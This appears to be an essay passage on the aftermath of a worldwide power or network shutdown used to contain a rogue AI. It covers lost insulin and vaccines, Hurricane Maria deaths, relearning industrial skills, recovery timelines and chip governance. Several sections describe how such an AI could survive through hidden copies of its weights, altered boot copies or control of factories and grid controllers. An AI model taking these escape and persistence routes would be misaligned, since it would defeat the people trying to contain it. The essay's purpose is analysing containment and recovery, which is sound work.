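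| Insulin | Fermentation tanks, purification and refrigeration | Within days or weeks of a patient's last dose, in type 1 diabetes |
| Antibiotics | Fermentation tanks, solvents and sterile packaging | Over months and years, as stocks run down |
| Vaccines | Cultures of cells or microbes, and refrigeration | Over several years, as more children grow up without them |

Around four million people worldwide depend on dialysis, and about nine million have type 1 diabetes. Before doctors began using insulin in 1922, most people with type 1 diabetes died within a year or two of becoming ill. Most adults would keep their immunity to measles, so the disease would become dangerous again mainly for children born after the vaccines ran out.

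Small groups might be able to make a few of these medicines. In Shanghai during the Second World War, Eva Saxl, a refugee with diabetes, and her husband Victor extracted enough insulin from water buffalo pancreases to keep her and some 200 other people alive. They had a textbook, access to a laboratory and a supply of chemicals, which a few towns might still have. But nine million patients would need far more insulin than a few laboratories could produce.

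### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

Puerto Rico's long blackout after Hurricane Maria shows which patients die first even when help is coming, and why the death toll from a shutdown would be hard to establish. Officials first counted 64 deaths from the hurricane. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) explain in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* that the island had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. The death of a patient whose oxygen machine stopped could therefore be recorded as due to lung disease alone.

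Later estimates compared the number of deaths with the number that researchers would have expected without the storm.

| Estimated deaths | How researchers reached the figure |
|---|---|
| 64 | Deaths that officials first attributed to the storm |
| 1,650 | Deaths from mid-September 2017 to March 2018, minus those in the same months a year earlier |
| 2,975 | The study for Puerto Rico's government by George Washington University |
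| 3,000 to 3,500 | A review of earlier estimates that allowed for people leaving the island |
| 4,645 | A Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households, with a range of about 800 to 8,500 |

Cowan and colleagues' figure of 1,650 is low mainly because many people left after the storm, and a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. By their own population figures, about 16,300 people would have died in those months at the previous year's rate, but 18,510 did, an excess of about 2,200. Researchers who think more people were away during those months get a higher excess. The household survey's figure is the least certain because it rests on a few dozen deaths in the sample.

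The causes of death fit a loss of services better than wind or flooding. Compared with the year before, the risk of dying of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, rose by 43 percent, of kidney failure by 17 percent, and of diabetes by 15 percent. More than three-quarters of the dead were 65 or older.

Deaths among people under 18 in Puerto Rico fell from 166 to 106, perhaps partly because families with children had left. In pre-industrial societies, by contrast, young children died in the greatest numbers. Puerto Rico also had outside help, and some patients could fly to mainland hospitals. Its death toll is therefore a guide to the early harm among old and sick people, but it badly understates the harm to children from a worldwide loss of industry.

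### People who live with little technology today

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, depend on industry, although people often cite them as proof that communities can manage without modern technology. They farm with horses, and most refuse electricity from the grid, but they buy steel tools, cloth, glass jars and bottled gas. Many cool their milk with diesel engines, and they go to ordinary hospitals when they are seriously ill. Their skills would be extremely valuable after a loss of industry, but there is only one Amish person for every 850 or so Americans, and many are children.

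Subsistence farmers, who grow most of what they eat, are far more numerous. Hundreds of millions of people in Africa and Asia already cook on wood fires and fetch their own water. In sub-Saharan Africa about 7 percent of children die before the age of five, a terrible figure by today's standards but much lower than in the palaces of 18th-century Europe. Some of the improvement comes from knowledge that would survive the loss of industry, and some from vaccines, antibiotics and mosquito nets, which are cheap but made in factories. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

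These farmers would be better prepared than most city dwellers, but they would still lose things they use every day. Their hoes and the parts of the village pump are usually made of factory steel. They normally carry water home in 20-litre plastic cans, and once those cracked, they would need potters, coopers or tinsmiths to make replacements.

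## Whether people could rebuild, and whether the machines would return

Few people in industrial countries could shape a clay water jar or fire a kiln. How much they would have to relearn, and how likely the AI would be to return afterwards, would both depend on how long the shutdown lasted.

| Length of the shutdown | What people would still have | Main obstacle to recovery | How AI could return |
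|---|---|---|---|
| A pause of weeks | Factories, trained staff and readable disks | Fear of restarting the AI | At once, on the same chips |
| A lost generation | Books, scrap metal, buildings and a few elderly experts | Lost skills and decayed equipment | After people had rebuilt the chip industry |
| Permanent pre-industrial living | Ruins, and books that somebody had looked after | Fuel, hunger or a refusal to rebuild | Only if industry came back |

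### Learning from books and from practice

Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* reports that he spent nine months and £1,187.54 copying a model that shops sold for less than five pounds. The original contained about 100 materials, which he cut to five: iron, copper, plastic, nickel and mica.

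Thwaites had the most trouble making the iron for his toaster. In *How I built a toaster*, he recalled that university metallurgy textbooks were "completely useless" to someone without a smelting plant. He instead followed a woodcut from the first Western textbook on the subject, using a leaf blower in place of the bellows. His furnace passed 1,200 °C, but the lump it produced shattered when he hammered it, according to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*. He finally made workable iron in a microwave oven, after trying different crucibles, times and charcoal mixtures. "I realized we're not innately smarter than our ancestors," he said in Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*. The finished toaster ran for 30 seconds.

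Thwaites did nearly all the work himself, and he said in Marketplace (2009) that he thought he would probably have mastered the old furnace after a few more attempts. A town could have one group run the furnace and another make the charcoal, and both could practise for years. It could also avoid smelting for decades by reheating scrap.

Experimental farms are more encouraging. From 1972 the archaeologist Peter Reynolds ran a replica Iron Age farm at Butser in Hampshire, where he had to rediscover methods that nobody had written down. He found, for example, that grain could survive the winter in a sealed pit in the chalk. The damp outer grain sprouts and uses up the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide it gives off keeps the rest dormant. A few years later, volunteers lived in another replica Iron Age settlement for a year while the BBC filmed them. But they began with tools, seed and livestock,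 and any of them could have gone home. People relearning to farm after losing industry would need their first harvests to succeed.

### The dispute over Tasmania

A community can also lose a skill it still needs. In a draft study of recovery from collapse, written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez cites the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, whose people lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Rodriguez also discusses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks skills tend to decay in small populations. His best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Henrich argued in 2004 that the few thousand Tasmanians then gradually lost bone tools, fitted cold-weather clothing and fishing.

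In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, by an average amount *a*, but their results vary, with a spread *b*. In a large group, somebody may therefore surpass the teacher by luck or ingenuity. The group's average skill rises only if it has more than *e*^(*a*/*b* − 0.58) learners. If *a* is seven times *b*, the group needs about 600 learners. If the skill is harder to copy and *a* is nine times *b*, it needs about 4,500.

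The anthropologist Dwight Read answered that the Tasmanians' tools suited their surroundings, and that among hunter-gatherers, climate and the risk of going hungry explain how complex tools are better than population does. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues added that people often learn from their parents instead of from the best expert available, which undermines the formula. However, a comparison of ten Pacific island societies found more kinds of fishing tools where more people lived. The Tasmanian evidence is poor, partly because colonists killed or displaced most of the Aboriginal population before anyone properly recorded what they could make.

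Even if Henrich is right, a world of billions would have plenty of people learning to farm. His model is more worrying for rare trades. A country might have only a few hundred people who can repair large transformers, and without transport or telephones each would be teaching a handful of apprentices in one town.

### Easier and harder than in 1750

People who lost industry would be starting again in very different conditions from those in which Britain first industrialised.

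| | In 1750 | After a loss of industry |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Doctors often blamed bad air | People know about germs |
| Metal | Most iron came from ore | Billions of tonnes of steel stand above ground |
| Knowledge | Most people could not read | Most adults can read, but many manuals exist only as computer files |
| Buildings | People had to build the factories and railways | Many already exist, though they decay |
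| Fuel | Britain had shallow coal near towns and ports | Much of the easily reached coal and oil has gone |
| Land | The world had about 800 million people to feed | It might have several billion |

Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, considers germ theory the most useful idea to pass on. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it should come with instructions for making glass, so that people could build a microscope and see the germs for themselves. He made some glass in a weekend from beach sand, seashells and soda ash. Metal would be easier to get than it was in 1750, because even after 1,000 years the rusted frame of a skyscraper would be a rich ore.

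The world has about 2.6 million libraries, so many books would survive almost any disaster. Dartnell complains that these books are badly organised for beginners, because they explain how industry does something today and omit the simpler, earlier methods. When he searched about ten gigabytes of documents on simple technology, he found 80 percent useless and perhaps 5 percent "absolute gold dust". Somebody would have to print that 5 percent while the printers still worked. Solid-state drives can lose their data after a few years without power, and magnetic tapes last a few decades at best. A generation without power could therefore destroy most copies of a rogue AI's weights, along with most of the world's digital repair manuals.

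### Coal, charcoal and hungry people

Dartnell expects survivors would struggle to find oil but not coal, because plenty of coal still lies close enough to the surface for open-cast mining. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. But the mine uses enormous machines to strip away the ground above the coal, and it is a long way from most cities. People with picks and ox carts would get far less from it.

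In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) considered whether people could rebuild if the coal had gone too. His answer, quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." Wind and water can turn generators, but people couldn't make solar panels at first, because the panels need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. People also need intense heat to smelt metal and make glass and cement. Without coal, that heat would have to come from charcoal, which steelmakers in Brazil still use.

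Growing wood for charcoal takes a great deal of land. Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850. Smelting each tonne with charcoal in a fairly efficient furnace would take about three tonnes of dry wood, or a year's growth from one and a half hectares of well-managed forest. Matching that output would take roughly 3.4 million hectares, about as much woodland as the whole United Kingdom has today.

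Dartnell's plan works best after a pandemic, which would kill most people and let forests grow back over their farms. After a worldwide power shutdown, billions of hungry people might still be alive, and they would want that land for wheat, which would leave less wood for the charcoal needed to make steel. A country whose government saved more lives in the first years might therefore wait longer for its steel industry.

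### How long recovery might take

Florian Jehn, who led the study of food trade after a loss of industry, estimates roughly from history that hunter-gatherers would need about 5,000 years to reach a modern economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 (Jehn, 2024). A society that still farmed could skip most of that, and he allows about 500 years for it to go from pre-industrial to industrial life. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn doubts that survivors could count on industrialising again, because it has happened independently only once and because later societies would have less coal and metal that was easy to extract.

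Rodriguez considers a worse case, in which people lose farming as well. She expects them to regain it quickly if the climate stays mild. Her best guess is that a farming society needs 10,000 years to industrialise, and she multiplies five factors to estimate how much faster survivors could do it.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods and scarcer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
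| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, which gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years. Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

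The estimated speed of recovery depends mostly on the factor for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, survivors would rebuild somewhere between half as fast and nine times as fast as their ancestors, so recovery could take longer than it did the first time. The 97 percent also depends on an assumption that people keep progressing until they either rebuild industry or die in a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, which leaves out the possibility that progress stalls. Rodriguez published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong, and said she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

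One reader of the draft was more optimistic than she was, and thought people could rebuild in about 200 years even from hunting and gathering, because they would know which inventions to aim for. Another was more pessimistic, and warned that expensive fuel might slow the economy until it grew no faster than the population, which would keep everyone poor.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died, although it could take centuries, according to a summary of his book *What We Owe the Future* by the video makers A Happier World. The 80 million survivors would have tools, buildings and libraries, and some would be engineers or chemists. He wants countries to stop burning coal partly so that such survivors would have some to use. The summary also cites Hiroshima, which regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. But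 Hiroshima, like Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, had outside help.

By Rodriguez's lowest estimate, a collapse in which people lost both industry and farming would have a 3 percent chance of being permanent. Officials considering a worldwide power shutdown would have to weigh that risk against the risk that the AI would cause permanent ruin.

### Turning the power back on

After a shutdown lasting weeks, people would still have the skills and equipment to restart industry, but they might also restart the AI if a working copy survived. Keeping the power and networks off while they searched for a copy would kill more people every week, and it would do little to help the search because investigators need electricity to examine computers.

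In this example, which uses invented numbers, a return of the AI would kill 4 billion people. The chance of a return starts at 10 percent and halves with each week of searching. A worldwide power shutdown kills 20 million people a week, while a network shutdown with the power on kills 1 million. The death tolls in the table are averages that include deaths from a possible return.

| Weeks before full restoration | Chance that the AI returns | Deaths if all power stays off | Deaths if only networks stay off |
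|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 400 million | 400 million |
| 2 | 2.5% | 140 million | 102 million |
| 4 | 0.6% | 105 million | 29 million |
| 6 | 0.2% | 126 million | 12 million |
| 8 | 0.04% | 162 million | 10 million |

With the power off, officials should stop searching after about four weeks. With only the networks off, they can search for twice as long and lose far fewer people. The comparison assumes that cutting the networks contains the AI as well as cutting the power does, which would be false if the AI already controlled a factory or a fleet of robots. It also assumes that the search keeps succeeding. If searchers could never find a well-hidden copy, the risk would stop falling, and further waiting would only add deaths.

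Partial restoration is therefore the most attractive choice if the power can be turned back on without the networks. Gruetzemacher points out that officials who had cut only the electricity could disconnect the networks before restoring it. Crews might restart power stations using hand-operated switches and voice radio, supply water pumps and hospitals first, and leave AI data centres without power. Gruetzemacher also suggests starting computers in a "safe mode" for checks, with a special version for AI data centres. The safe mode would have to load from a trusted copy, since an AI with enough access could have altered the copy already on the machine.

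### New hardware or simpler computers

Replacing every suspect computer would be safer, but people need computers to make new ones. A modern chip factory contains thousands of computer-controlled machines and relies on suppliers in many countries. Engineers who used the old machines to make new ones would first have to make sure the old ones contained no hidden programs. They could start with the controllers in waterworks and power stations, where such a program could do the most harm, and leave office computers for later.

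Those controllers could also be much simpler. A basic industrial controller might have one megabyte of memory, so it would take a million of them to hold a one-terabyte model, which would then run too slowly to be useful. Power companies ran large grids with telephones and electromechanical relays before they had digital controls. Going back to such equipment would make it hard for an AI to hide in the grid, but operators might have to disconnect many of the batteries and solar panels that need faster control.

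After a lost generation, simple chips might be the only kind people could make. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage. The best AI chips have more than 200 billion. Zeloof also had the advantage of buying his silicon wafers ready-made, while Thwaites made his own iron.

### Who would enforce a limit on AI chips

A government could let ordinary computers return and keep the powerful AI chips switched off. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a similar policy to prevent a disaster. They want countries to build an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to stop advanced AI development everywhere, and then use it for a Halt that might last decades. The Halt would end once researchers could justify confidence that further progress was safe. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research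 Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of the current course.

Barnett and Scher leave open how governments could use chip controls to sustain such a long ban. Their agenda of about 400 research questions includes which computers to monitor after a Halt begins and what could restrain AI besides limits on hardware. A limit on chips alone would become less effective as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit set at a thousandth of the computing power a dangerous model needs today would stop preventing such a model after just over six years. Barnett and Scher therefore also want to protect the algorithms, which are harder to count than chips.

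International inspectors could enforce the limit if the main powers let them in. Otherwise, countries might police each other by threatening to sabotage any forbidden project. Barnett and Scher think these threats could slow AI development, but they rate the risk of war as high. Each country would also need to know what its rivals were building, which would be difficult after a network shutdown.

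After a pause of weeks, governments would still have inspectors, customs officers and records of who had bought the chips. If the pause lasted a generation, the old chips would mostly be useless, and a new chip factory would be hard to hide. But there might be no international body left to object, and the first country to build a factory would gain a large advantage over its neighbours.

### Whether people would build the machines again

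Survivors of a disaster caused by AI might want nothing more to do with it. Rodriguez found it implausible that they would reject technology altogether for long, because every group would have to reject it indefinitely, and forcing the unwilling to comply would take advanced weapons and surveillance. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods but others have not.

Giving up AI would be much easier than giving up technology, because people can have tractors, antibiotics and telephones without it. Butler's Erewhonians made a similar compromise by keeping their older machines. The temptation to bring AI back would be smaller in a poor country with a few simple computers than in a rich one with millions of idle AI chips. After a pause of weeks, the companies that built the AI would still have staff, customers and debts, and would soon ask to switch some of it back on.

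*Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on repeated collapses, defines recovery as regaining technology up to the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. By that definition, a society that had fully recovered from an AI disaster would be about to face the same danger again. It might also reach that point faster than the first time, because its engineers would know that such machines were possible and could learn roughly how to build one from printed research papers.

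Haydn Belfield, who has studied collapse and existential risk, thinks collapse is unlikely to be permanent. In a comment on the summary of MacAskill's chapter, he wrote that the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. A government that took power by controlling the food and the first working power stations might be more willing than today's governments to build a dangerous AI, and its subjects might have no way to object.

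Pre-industrial living would keep the machines from returning for as long as it lasted, but a great many children would die because of it. Nobody could guarantee that it would last. Any region with coal, scrap steel and a good library would have a reason to rebuild industry, and its neighbours, with no industry of their own, could do little to stop it.
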